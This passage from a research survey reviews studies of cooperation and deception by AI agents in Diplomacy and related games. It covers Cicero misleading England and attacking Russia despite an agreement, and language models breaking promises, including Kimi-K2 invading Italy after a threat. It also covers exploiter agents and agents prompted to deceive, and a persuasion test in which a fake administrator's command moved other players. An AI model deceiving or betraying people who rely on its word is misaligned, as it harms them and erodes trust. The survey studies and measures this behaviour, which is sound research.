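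Cicero's plans also constrain only some of what it says. Its intents leave out the moves of third players. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding them, but richer intents would have been harder to label and to plan with. Little therefore keeps the language model truthful when Cicero discusses a third player, explains an old move or chats about itself. Its promises about later turns are only weakly tied to its plans, because the planner does not choose those orders.

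Cicero can also mislead people by leaving things out. The filter that helps it conceal an attack does not check whether the remaining messages leave the target with accurate beliefs.

The Cicero team answered questions about lying on Reddit in December 2022, using the account MetaAI_Official. One member wrote that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Another, Andrew Goff, said Cicero lied only "by accident." He said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

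### Four transcripts

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) made the main case against Cicero in *AI Deception*, a survey published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require an AI system to have beliefs or goals of its own. They searched the records of Cicero's games and found what they considered premeditated deception, betrayal and outright lies.

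Park and colleagues' most serious example comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany on a move into the North Sea, then promised England support if anyone attacked there. Afterwards it told Germany to go ahead and said that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind, because it had planned the betrayal before it made the promise.

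The LessWrong post *we need to talk about cicero* raises the possibility that Cicero may have changed plans several times, and so did intend to help England when it promised to. The post considers this an absurd way to think about deception and argues that the effect on England matters more than what happened inside the program.

Cicero could have changed its plan several times, but the order of the messages rules out a single change. It worked out each plan afresh from the board and the conversations, and had no separate memory for storing a scheme. But its agreement with Germany stayed in the conversation record and made an attack more likely in every new plan, so repeated changes are not the most natural explanation. It is also possible that the message to England contradicted Cicero's plan and got past the filter, which missed about a third of such messages in Meta's test. The published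 exchange includes only the messages, without a record of the intent behind each one, which could settle the question. It does show that Cicero misled England and then took part in an attack that relied on England's mistake.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone and soon after proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero seems to have changed its plan, since nothing suggests it was already planning the attack when it made the agreement. But a demilitarized zone is only useful if it lasts for several turns. Cicero planned only one turn ahead, so even when it made the agreement, it had no plan to keep it for that long.

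In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take territory from Turkey and then betray Austria. The attack is again consistent with a change of plan, but the explanation is harder to trust because intents gave Cicero little control over how it explained its actions. The answer may have been accurate, since the planner predicts other players' moves, but the language model could have produced it whatever the real reason was.

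In the fourth example, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This is best explained as a language error, because the model gave the kind of excuse a person might give and had no planned move behind it. Park and colleagues point out that the excuse may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. But Cicero's researchers had already decided to hide that it was a program, so they share responsibility for that deception.

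It hardly matters which of these explanations is right under Park and colleagues' definition, because a false belief can count whatever process produced it. But "premeditated" describes an intention, which their definition was meant to avoid having to establish. The definition also requires a systematic pattern, and a handful of selected exchanges cannot show how often Cicero misled people when it sent more than 5,000 messages in the league.

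Other accounts have simplified the dispute, some in Cicero's favor and some against it. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* reported that Cicero's creators had removed its ability to lie, a claim the design does not support. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Cicero became better at deception the more it was used, but the transcripts in the preprint include no comparison over time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, repeated the charge of premeditated deception as established fact.

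### Comparing promises with moves

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often Cicero broke its word in their 24 games with people. Each game had two to four human players. People filled 69 seats across the games, and some played more than once. The researchers recruited them on Diplomacy forums and paid at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Players had ten minutes to negotiate each turn, and the games produced 27,665 messages.

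Before each negotiation, people entered the orders they would give if nobody talked. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the intents it had computed. They then used a parser trained on hand-labeled Diplomacy conversations to translate messages into specific moves, which they compared with the final orders.

Suppose Germany plans to move to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany then moves to Sweden, the method counts this as successful persuasion by England. If Germany agrees to Sweden but moves to Norway, the method counts this as a broken commitment. The method does not account for why a player broke a commitment, so it treats a planned lie and an unannounced change of plan the same way.

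| Sender and recipient | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| People to Cicero | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero. This is partly because Cicero sends so many messages, which lowers its deception rate even if it breaks just as many commitments. Cicero broke 53 commitments to people and people broke 63 to Cicero, a much smaller gap than the one between their deception rates.

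The detector was also unreliable. In a check of about 4,800 messages, only 51% of those it flagged were broken commitments, and it found 71% of the ones that experts identified. It could not detect when a player agreed to an alliance with no intention of honoring it, and it checked only one message back, so it would miss some of the behavior that Park and colleagues describe. Still, Cicero seems to have kept its word on specific moves about as well as people did, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of it as an unusually dishonest player.

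The human players also labeled their own lies, marking 273 messages to Cicero and 45 messages to other people as deliberately deceptive. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5% and 2%, so people still lied more often to Cicero, but the relative difference is smaller. The researchers suggest that people expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

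People also suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions are weak evidence of lying, since they correctly identified only five lies in one another's messages. They also knew that a program was playing, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were Cicero.

Some human players broke promises in much the same way as Cicero. One, playing France, agreed to keep Burgundy clear, labeled that message truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. Changing plans without telling anyone is therefore ordinary behavior in Diplomacy, though that doesn't make it less harmful to the player who relied on the promise.

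### Spotting an offer that is too good to be true

Cicero has no lie detector, but part of it can help to build one. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used its value model to flag deceptive proposals. Their method, CTRL-D, takes a proposal in which one player asks another to make a move and promises something in return. It then calculates three differences:

| Measure | Definition |
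|---|---|
| Bait | How much the recipient gains by accepting, if the proposer keeps the promise |
| Switch | How much the recipient loses if they accept and the proposer breaks the promise |
| Edge | How much the proposer gains when the recipient accepts and the proposer follows a different plan |

Suppose the recipient can expect 20% of the final score by refusing, 26% by accepting an honest offer, and 12% by accepting a false one. The bait is 6 percentage points (26 minus 20), and the switch is 14 (26 minus 12). If the recipient's cooperation would raise a dishonest proposer's expected score from 18% to 25%, the edge is 7 points. A small neural network uses these three numbers and a representation of the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie.

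The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had labeled 80 of the messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, a precision of 95%. It therefore caught 19 of the 80 lies, a recall of 24%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, caught 55% of the lies but flagged nearly half of all messages, so its precision was under 10%.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposed moves that it could extract and evaluate. It therefore largely cannot detect insincere declarations of friendship or false excuses, such as Cicero's story about a girlfriend. Precision fell to 73% on Meta's larger collection of games, where reviewers compared the flagged messages with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D would be useful as an occasional warning, but a player could not assume that an offer was honest because CTRL-D had not flagged it.

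### When breaking an agreement pays

Cicero's planner put no value on a reputation for honesty. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied what happens when other players punish broken promises. Their DeepMind agents made agreements about the next turn in one of two fixed forms, rather than in natural language. Two players could make a peace agreement not to attack each other, or a full agreement that specified every order both would give. To find good terms, the agents simulated the next turn under different agreements and compared them using the Nash bargaining solution.

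The researchers first made the agreements binding, which turned them into contracts. Agents that could sign full contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. With peace contracts, they won up to 56% more often. The researchers then removed enforcement and introduced several kinds of agent:

| Agent | Behavior after making an agreement |
|---|---|
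| Baseline negotiator | Always keeps it |
| Simple deviator | Plays as if the agreement did not exist |
| Conditional deviator | Assumes the partner will keep it and chooses the most profitable response |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps it, but stops dealing with any player who breaks one |
| Sanctioning agent | Keeps it, but tries to harm any player who breaks one |
| Learned deviator | Keeps it until breaking it looks profitable and retaliation looks weak |

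Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as baseline negotiators. Refusing to deal with them again reduced their advantage, and sanctions worked better. After a broken agreement, a sanctioning agent chose the action with the highest value of

own chance of winning − chance that the player who broke the agreement wins

Suppose one action gives a sanctioning agent a 20% chance of winning and the other player a 10% chance, while another action gives them 18% and 5%. The agent chooses the second action because it leaves a larger gap between their chances, 13 percentage points instead of 10. It gives up 2 points of its own chance to lower the other player's by 5. When most players in a game were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than the agents they cheated.

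To get a deviator that waits for the right moment, the researchers adjusted the learned deviator's two thresholds, for the gain from breaking an agreement and for the other players' ability to retaliate, so that it won as often as possible against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its peace agreements and 99.7% of its full agreements. In the games where it broke a peace agreement, it did so on turn 82 on average, out of about 101 turns. It won 53% of those games, but over all games it won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

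The learned deviator kept nearly all its agreements because this helped it win, so its honesty was partly emergent. But the researchers had programmed it to keep agreements by default, and it learned only when to break them. They had also programmed the other agents to punish it when it did. Punishing makes an agent less likely to win, so agents that were free to learn might stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues therefore describe the arrangement as only close to an equilibrium.

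Cicero sometimes punished players too, but for a different reason. A team member posting as MetaAI_Official wrote that when all actions are equally good for Cicero's score, it falls back on humanlike play, which can include retaliation. This retaliation comes from imitating people, not from a plan to deter betrayal. Players in the league also could not see one another's usernames, so they had little reason to protect their reputations beyond a single game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents could strengthen the incentive to cooperate.

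### Winning without persuading

Wongkamjan and colleagues argue that Cicero wins more through tactics than communication. In their games with people, about 8% of both Cicero's and people's messages were attempts to persuade another player to make a particular move. People acted on 21.1% of one another's attempts but only 10.9% of Cicero's, yet Cicero still won most of the games. This fits their experiment with copies of Cicero, where the choice of country affected the results far more than the kind of messages did.

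The results also varied by country. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers, and people finished with 1.0. As Italy, which requires careful coordination of armies and fleets, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people 3.9. The researchers take this as a sign that people can keep up where coordination matters most. The comparison is rough, though, because the 69 human seats were spread unevenly over seven countries.

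Cicero rarely broke specific commitments, and Meta's expert raters found most of its messages consistent with its plans. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, therefore went too far in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) when he called what Cicero says "garbage" that does not reflect what it is doing. The problem seems to be that its messages seldom changed other players' plans. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they could make plans with the AI players, compared with 31% for other players in general.

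People may also have ignored good suggestions because they came from a program. That would make Cicero look less persuasive than it was in the league, where its opponents thought it was human. A better test of the argument about tactics would be to restrict Cicero's messages in games against people and see whether it still won. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned 5 to 10 such games but reported no results. Cicero would probably do worse without messages, as it did in Meta's simulations.

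Cicero's victories show that it could get enough help, or avoid enough attacks, to outgrow its rivals, but they are weak evidence of how it treated the players who helped it. The score counts only a player's own territory, and Kramár and colleagues' deviators show that an agent can win by cheating its partners. In the game where Cicero misled England about the North Sea, it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

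A better measure of cooperativeness would be how often Cicero kept its word on turns when it could have gained by breaking a promise. Its own value model could estimate the gain, much as CTRL-D does for suspicious offers. The studies of Cicero count broken promises without separating these turns from those on which it had nothing to gain. They also do not report whether players who made deals with Cicero did better than they would have without the deals.

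## Language models playing Diplomacy

Cicero needed training on human games and a separate planner. General-purpose language models can play Diplomacy without either if a program, called a harness, describes the board to them in words. Duffy, Paech and colleagues built such a harness in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) and refined its descriptions until models with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware, could finish whole games.

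### From a board to a prompt

The harness gives each model the positions of all units, the owners of the supply centers, earlier orders, and a note on each region where the model has a unit. For an Italian army in Venice, the note lists the neighboring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers Italy does not control, with the shortest route to each. The prompt also includes the model's own goals, its private diary, and its rating of every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

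Models then exchange private or public messages, with three rounds per turn in the main tests. Afterwards, each model summarizes the talks and lists the agreements it intends to honor. The prompt includes a warning that the model will not have the full conversation when it chooses its orders, so it may forget any agreement it leaves out of the summary.

To reduce mistakes, the harness gives the model a list of possible orders. If the model still gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if that fails, the unit holds its position. Even so, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, depending on the model. The list includes orders to support the model's own units, but the model has to work out for itself how to support other players' units, which matters for cooperation.

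Each game gets a single score:

score = last year in play + supply centers held at that point + years left at victory (winners only)

The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. Under that scoring, a player who survives to the final year, 1925, with 10 centers scores 25 + 10 = 35, and one who wins in 1915 with 18 centers scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. Keeping a promise or helping an ally earns no points by itself.

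Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points, Kimi-K2 40.6, and Mistral-Small 31.1. Larger models generally did better, though many margins of error overlapped.

The other players rated o3 much more favorably than Kimi-K2, even when o3 had a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspect that these friendships hurt o3's results because it was reluctant to take territory from allies. In games without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 in games with messages. Only the first lead was statistically significant, but that does not show that the two leads differ, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

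### Promises that take work to keep

Duffy and colleagues also tracked the promises that four models made over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and sorted them by type, and another compared them with the orders that followed. The table shows how often each model broke each type of promise.

| Model | Not to attack, or to protect | To stay out of a conflict | To join an attack | To support a unit or position |
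|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as an emergent understanding of strategic cost, with models breaking the promises that would most limit their freedom. But the pattern may also arise because some promises are easier to keep than others. A player can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, and many of the models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Supporting an ally requires an order that exactly matches the ally's move, and the harness does not list such orders, so many of the broken support promises may be failures of ability. The judge was also told to count phrases such as "Let's" and "We should" as promises, so it may have counted suggestions that the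 other player rejected, which would not commit either player.

Promises not to attack are better evidence of willingness, because breaking one usually takes a deliberate move. Kimi-K2 broke 49% of its defensive promises, and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 19%. In one game, Kimi-K2 as France threatened to invade Italy unless it withdrew two armies. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway. In its private diary, Kimi-K2 described the attack as preparation for further expansion. But each model played only eight games, and the check on the judge was weak. Three copies of GPT-4o that differed only in how randomly they chose their words agreed on 84% of 50 messages, but they could all share the same bias.

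A separate experiment tested persuasion. Every other player initially considered Turkey an enemy, and Turkey had one turn of talks to change their minds. Copies of Mistral-Small played the other six countries, and the researchers told Turkey which approach to use. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. Duffy and colleagues give success rates of 11% for lies and 31% for a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. An attempt counted as a success if another player raised its rating of Turkey by at least one step, so the experiment does not show whether any player would have stopped attacking.

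### More players, more talk

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on an easier version of Diplomacy. A model played France, without negotiation, against six countries that never moved or built units. OpenAI's o1-preview won in 7 game years, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16, while a human player took 8. Seven other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, failed to win within 20 years, so their results against active opponents reflect weak play as well as weak cooperation.

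The researchers then divided the seven countries among two to five agents and ran each arrangement with and without negotiation. The table shows the tested model's final supply centers, first without negotiation and then with it. The countries the model played determine the second column.

| Agents | Tested model's starting centers | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 27, 15 | 22, 18 | 16, 15 |
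| 3 | 7 | 20, 10 | 15, 18 | 6, 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 17, 10 | 15, 17 | 7, 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 15, 4 | 1, 6 | 0, 1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models perform worse as the number of agents grows. But the tested model controlled three countries in the two-agent games and only one in the four- and five-agent games, so it would probably have finished with fewer supply centers in the larger games even if it had played equally well against any number of opponents.

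With negotiation, o1 ended with fewer centers in every arrangement, while GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo ended with more in all but the two-agent games. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts o1's planning. In the four-agent games, however, 85% of o1's moves succeeded with negotiation and 70% without, so its orders did not become less competent. Its attacks on other players' units fell from 64 to 12 with negotiation, which points to another explanation. Some of that drop follows from having fewer units, but negotiating for peace may also have made o1 less willing to attack. In a separate game among six models, it sent about nine messages promoting peace for every one provoking conflict, compared with about three for GPT-4o. Each figure in the table seems to come from a single game, though, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

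Negotiation led to very little practical help between players. The language models talked about alliances but hardly ever gave orders to support another player's attack, which are what make alliances valuable. In the 12 games with negotiation, the three tested models gave 42 of these orders, and nine succeeded. In the 12 games without it, they gave 26, and five succeeded. Cicero and its human partners coordinated far more often, though by a broader measure.

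### How people and models word their messages

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studies the style of these conversations. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to label messages from 4,000 human games for eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, reasoning, building rapport, apologizing, giving personal thoughts, complimenting and reassuring. They had first compared several models' labels with their own on 128 messages, and the models agreed with them more closely than earlier crowd workers had.

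People who used more of any tactic in a given year tended to gain more supply centers that year. The correlations were strongest for discussing moves (0.24) and building rapport (0.20). Players who write more use more of every tactic, so the researchers also controlled for how much each player wrote. Discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reassurance and sharing information were associated with losses. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the gains, because a player about to take a center with an ally's help has more moves to discuss.

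To compare people with models, Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 rounds of negotiation from the human games and had each model write a reply in a player's place. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, a version of Llama trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Magistral came closest to the human mix of tactics. The Llama version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was furthest from it and often affirmed an alliance without proposing any orders.

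Further training on 18,420 human messages, all from turns in which the player was gaining ground, moved all three models closer to human style. The models were small, however, and wrote single replies instead of playing full games. It is unknown whether a more human style would have won them more help.

### Points for disarming

Ordinary Diplomacy is an awkward test of cooperation because whatever two allies gain, someone else loses. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, kept the map and the orders but changed the scoring. At the end of every year, each player receives

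welfare points = supply centers − military units

The game ends after a fixed number of years, with no victory for reaching 18 centers, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

A player with five centers earns nothing that year with five units, 3 points with two units, and 5 points with none. If the players hold all 34 centers between them, they earn 0 points in total if they all arm to the limit and 34 if they all disband all their units, so everyone can gain at once. But an undefended center is easy to take, so disarming makes sense only if the neighbors disarm too or somebody would punish an attack.

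Mukobi and colleagues proved that self-interested players can sustain such a peace on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral center, everyone disbands in an agreed year, and if anyone deviates, the others seize that player's centers. This is a Nash equilibrium for any agreed year except two years before the end, when a cheat could take undefended centers and the others would not have time to retaliate. Disbanding in the last winter is safe because no one can attack afterwards, but it earns points only once. Disbanding earlier is better for everyone but requires more cooperation, since players have to be ready to rearm and punish a cheat together.

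The researchers tested six models from 2022 and 2023 in ten-year games, with copies of one model playing all seven countries. To score a game, they multiplied the players' average yearly points and took the seventh root, so a single player with no points makes the score zero. An ideal peace, with five centers each for six players and four for the seventh, would score about 4.8. GPT-4 did best, and only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat players who chose their orders at random. Copies of GPT-4 took neutral centers, soon began to disband their units, and very rarely tried to enter one another's territory.

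To test how stable this peace was, the researchers replaced one or two players with an exploiter. It behaved like GPT-4 until the others had ten or fewer units in total, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy and seized territory. Once it had more than ten centers, or two years remained, it switched back and disarmed to collect its points.

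A single exploiter could profit from the other players' restraint. A pair of exploiters took more of the map but had to share it. The victims often kept disbanding units while a neighbor attacked, and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker. Their cooperation therefore lacked the threat of punishment that sustains the theoretical equilibrium. Training to be agreeable would explain this, as would a poor grasp of the danger. The size of the exploiters' gains is uncertain because the researchers ran only one game for each exploiter or pair. The results also date from 2023, so they don't show whether a current model would rearm in time.

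Mukobi and colleagues also ran GPT-4 under the ordinary rules, where it often moved against occupied regions and planned joint attacks on third players. In messages to other players, it described its aggressive moves as "defensive." Players took far more centers from one another than in Welfare Diplomacy. The model's aggression thus varied with the game, but the researchers changed the prompt along with the scoring, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the incentives from that of the instructions.

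### Secret goals on a smaller map

*Cooperate to Compete* tests newer models in a game based on Risk, with less of the tactical complexity that makes Diplomacy hard for them. Four players fight over 12 territories, ten of them grouped into four regions. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to achieve their goal wins. There are only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same regions or completely different ones. Players see only the territories they own or border.

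Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but nothing enforces any agreements made there. Each player can also place up to two extra troops per turn on other players' territory. These troops are lost if unused, so a player loses nothing directly by giving them away, although doing so strengthens a rival.

The researchers had 40 students and faculty members play 82 games, each against three language models. They then reran the same starting positions with models in all four seats. The six models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

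| Measure | People | Average across the six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

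(The paper also gives people's deal rate as 83.5% in one place, which would still be well below the models' rates.)

People received five or six promises of troops for every one they made, while the models on average made more than they received. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro won as often as people did while promising troops about eight times as often.

People were significantly less reliable partners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the difference between people and the six-model average could easily be chance (p = 0.43), so the paper's description of people as significantly less reliable than the models is too broad. The comparison is also uneven because people always played against programs. Cicero's human opponents lied to it more often than to one another, and the people here may also have felt less bound by a promise to a machine.

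The models clearly benefited from negotiating. In a larger set of 162 starting positions, they won 22.2% of games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when they could not. Copies of Cicero, by contrast, gained almost nothing from sending real messages instead of random ones.

### Betrayal under orders to win

Most of these players were told to win, and the language models' training data probably included plenty about Diplomacy and its reputation for betrayal. One could therefore object that a broken promise shows only that the model understood its role. Duffy and colleagues' prompts strengthen this objection, because even the standard version, which they call minimal, sets the goal of "world domination" and tells the model to expand aggressively. More forceful versions raised Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9, but the researchers did not report whether those prompts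 also changed how often it kept its promises.

The objection is sound for absolute rates. Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises overall, but that rate is no guide to its behavior outside a war game. Comparing models under the same instructions is more informative. For example, Kimi-K2 readily broke defensive promises, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly kept them. Varying the instructions is better still, and *Cooperate to Compete* did this by adding a line or two of advice to one player's prompt.

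| Added advice | Negotiations with deception | Agreements kept | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 71% | 22% |
| Keep negotiating with one chosen partner | 7% | 77% | 17% |
| Ask for troops | 23% | 70% | 31% |
| Propose deals in your own favor | 30% | 64% | 31% |
| Use deception when necessary | 83% | 62% | 33% |

Depending on this advice, agents deceived in 7% to 83% of negotiations, although the game and the goal stayed the same, so the order to win did not fully determine their behavior. Agents told to propose deals in their own favor also deceived more and kept fewer agreements, although they had not been told to lie. That is better evidence of a model's own inclinations than the last row, where it was following instructions. Agents told to stay with one partner deceived less and kept more agreements, even though that advice did not mention honesty.

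The share of agreements kept varied much less, from 62% to 77%. Even agents told to deceive kept most of their agreements. This measure is also more reliable, because a program checked agreements against later moves, whereas GPT-5.2 judged deception partly from the agents' private reasoning. An agent told to deceive might describe ordinary persuasion as deception, which would inflate the 83% figure.

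Even the prompt without added advice encouraged agents to form alliances and propose mutually beneficial deals, although it also called the negotiation action "collude" and reminded them that deals were non-binding. The alliances in this game are therefore only partly emergent.

The added advice did not include an instruction to keep promises. Such an instruction sharply reduced breaches in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, and testing one here would measure how many wins a model gives up by being honest. The deceptive agents won more often, which suggests that honesty would reduce a model's wins, at least against other language models, the only opponents they faced.

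## Learning agents in grid-world dilemmas and Melting Pot

Cicero and the language models had learned from human examples before they played Diplomacy, whereas reinforcement learners usually start from random behavior. Researchers often study these learners in grid worlds, simple two-dimensional maps on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents have no human examples to copy, usually cannot talk to each other, and learn only from a reward. If they cooperate, the cause must lie in the game, the reward or the learning method, and researchers can change each of these separately.

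### Cooperation that takes many steps

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is a single move. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) points out that real dilemmas rarely work this way. People who share a fishery fairly do so through hundreds of small decisions, none of which is simply "cooperate." The paper therefore treats cooperation as a property of a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its action in each situation.

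To find out whether a game is a dilemma, they train some policies that behave cooperatively and others that defect, let them play one another, and record the average rewards. R is the reward for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. T goes to a defector whose partner cooperates, and S to that partner. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

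The third condition means that cooperating beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The last two describe greed (T > R) and fear of being exploited (P > S) as motives for defecting. The prisoner's dilemma has both, while the stag hunt has only fear.

Leibo and colleagues built two such games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, which are worth 1 point each and grow back after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Firing earns no points, so it helps the attacker only by leaving them more apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are within that distance.

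Each agent trained its own neural network to estimate the future reward from each action, treating the other agent as part of the environment. After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, a larger bonus for joint captures and a wider capture distance led to more joint hunting. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

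Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this difference by how hard each behavior is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. A payoff table would not show these differences in skill, because both games can produce the table of a prisoner's dilemma.

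Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily in both games. This is surprising because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. In Gathering, however, an attack takes time now and brings extra apples later. The agents' networks also had no memory of earlier steps, so an agent could hardly reward a rival for past restraint.

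Agents in these games behaved peacefully and acted jointly without an altered reward or a special learning method. But this cooperation was modest. Agents in Gathering were peaceful mostly because attacking gained them little, and the wolves hunted together most when the designers had set a high reward for it. Agents with a stronger incentive to defect usually did so.

### Cleanup, Harvest and a dislike of inequality

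Hughes, Leibo and colleagues introduced two harder games for five agents in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). In both, an apple is worth 1 point, and selfish behavior benefits the agent immediately but harms the group later.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate body of water, where waste builds up. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and above a certain level none grow at all. Each game starts with waste just above that level, so nobody earns anything until someone cleans. Cleaning brings no reward and keeps the cleaner away from the apples.

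In Harvest, the chance that an apple grows back depends on how many other apples lie within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0% | Never |

A game lasts 1,000 steps, so the group loses many future apples when agents strip a patch down to its last one or two. Taking the last apple destroys the patch permanently. The agent that eats the apple gets the whole benefit, while all five agents share the loss.

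Ordinary selfish learners failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues identify two obstacles. First, an agent that holds back or cleans leaves more for free riders, so the agents have to change their behavior together. Second, each agent has to connect what it does now with losses that come much later, while four other learners keep changing their behavior.

The researchers tried to overcome both obstacles by altering the reward. They adapted a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike earning either less or more than others. In its original form, player i's utility is

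uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the player's own reward, N is the number of players, and the sums run over the other players j. The α term resembles envy and the β term guilt. Suppose one of five players has 10 points and the others have 4 each. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that worked best, the leader's utility is 10 − 0.05 × 6 = 9.7, and each of the others has a utility of 4 − 5/4 × 6 = −3.5. In the grid worlds, players earn rewards at different times, so the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for progressively less.

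Guilt helped in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose. Envy did not help in that game. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could make the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much. The group lost a great deal of reward to these fines, because each one took 1 point from the agent that imposed it and 50 from its target, equal to the reward from 51 apples.

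When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared, which suggests that the signals helped partly because they came early. An agent with the guilt signal is penalized as soon as it pulls ahead, long before the apples stop growing. The selfish learners therefore failed both because they lacked an incentive to cooperate and because they could not learn about distant consequences.

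The agents learned to clean and police on their own, but only after the researchers had built in a concern for others' rewards. Which kind of concern worked depended on the game. Guilt made agents easy to exploit, so it worked only when nearly the whole group had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that evolution among learning agents might produce such preferences without a designer, but they did not test this.

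### Learning that allows for the other's learning

Another approach leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent learns. An ordinary learner treats its partner's current behavior as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which an agent also considers how its own behavior will change what its partner learns next. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a potential partner.

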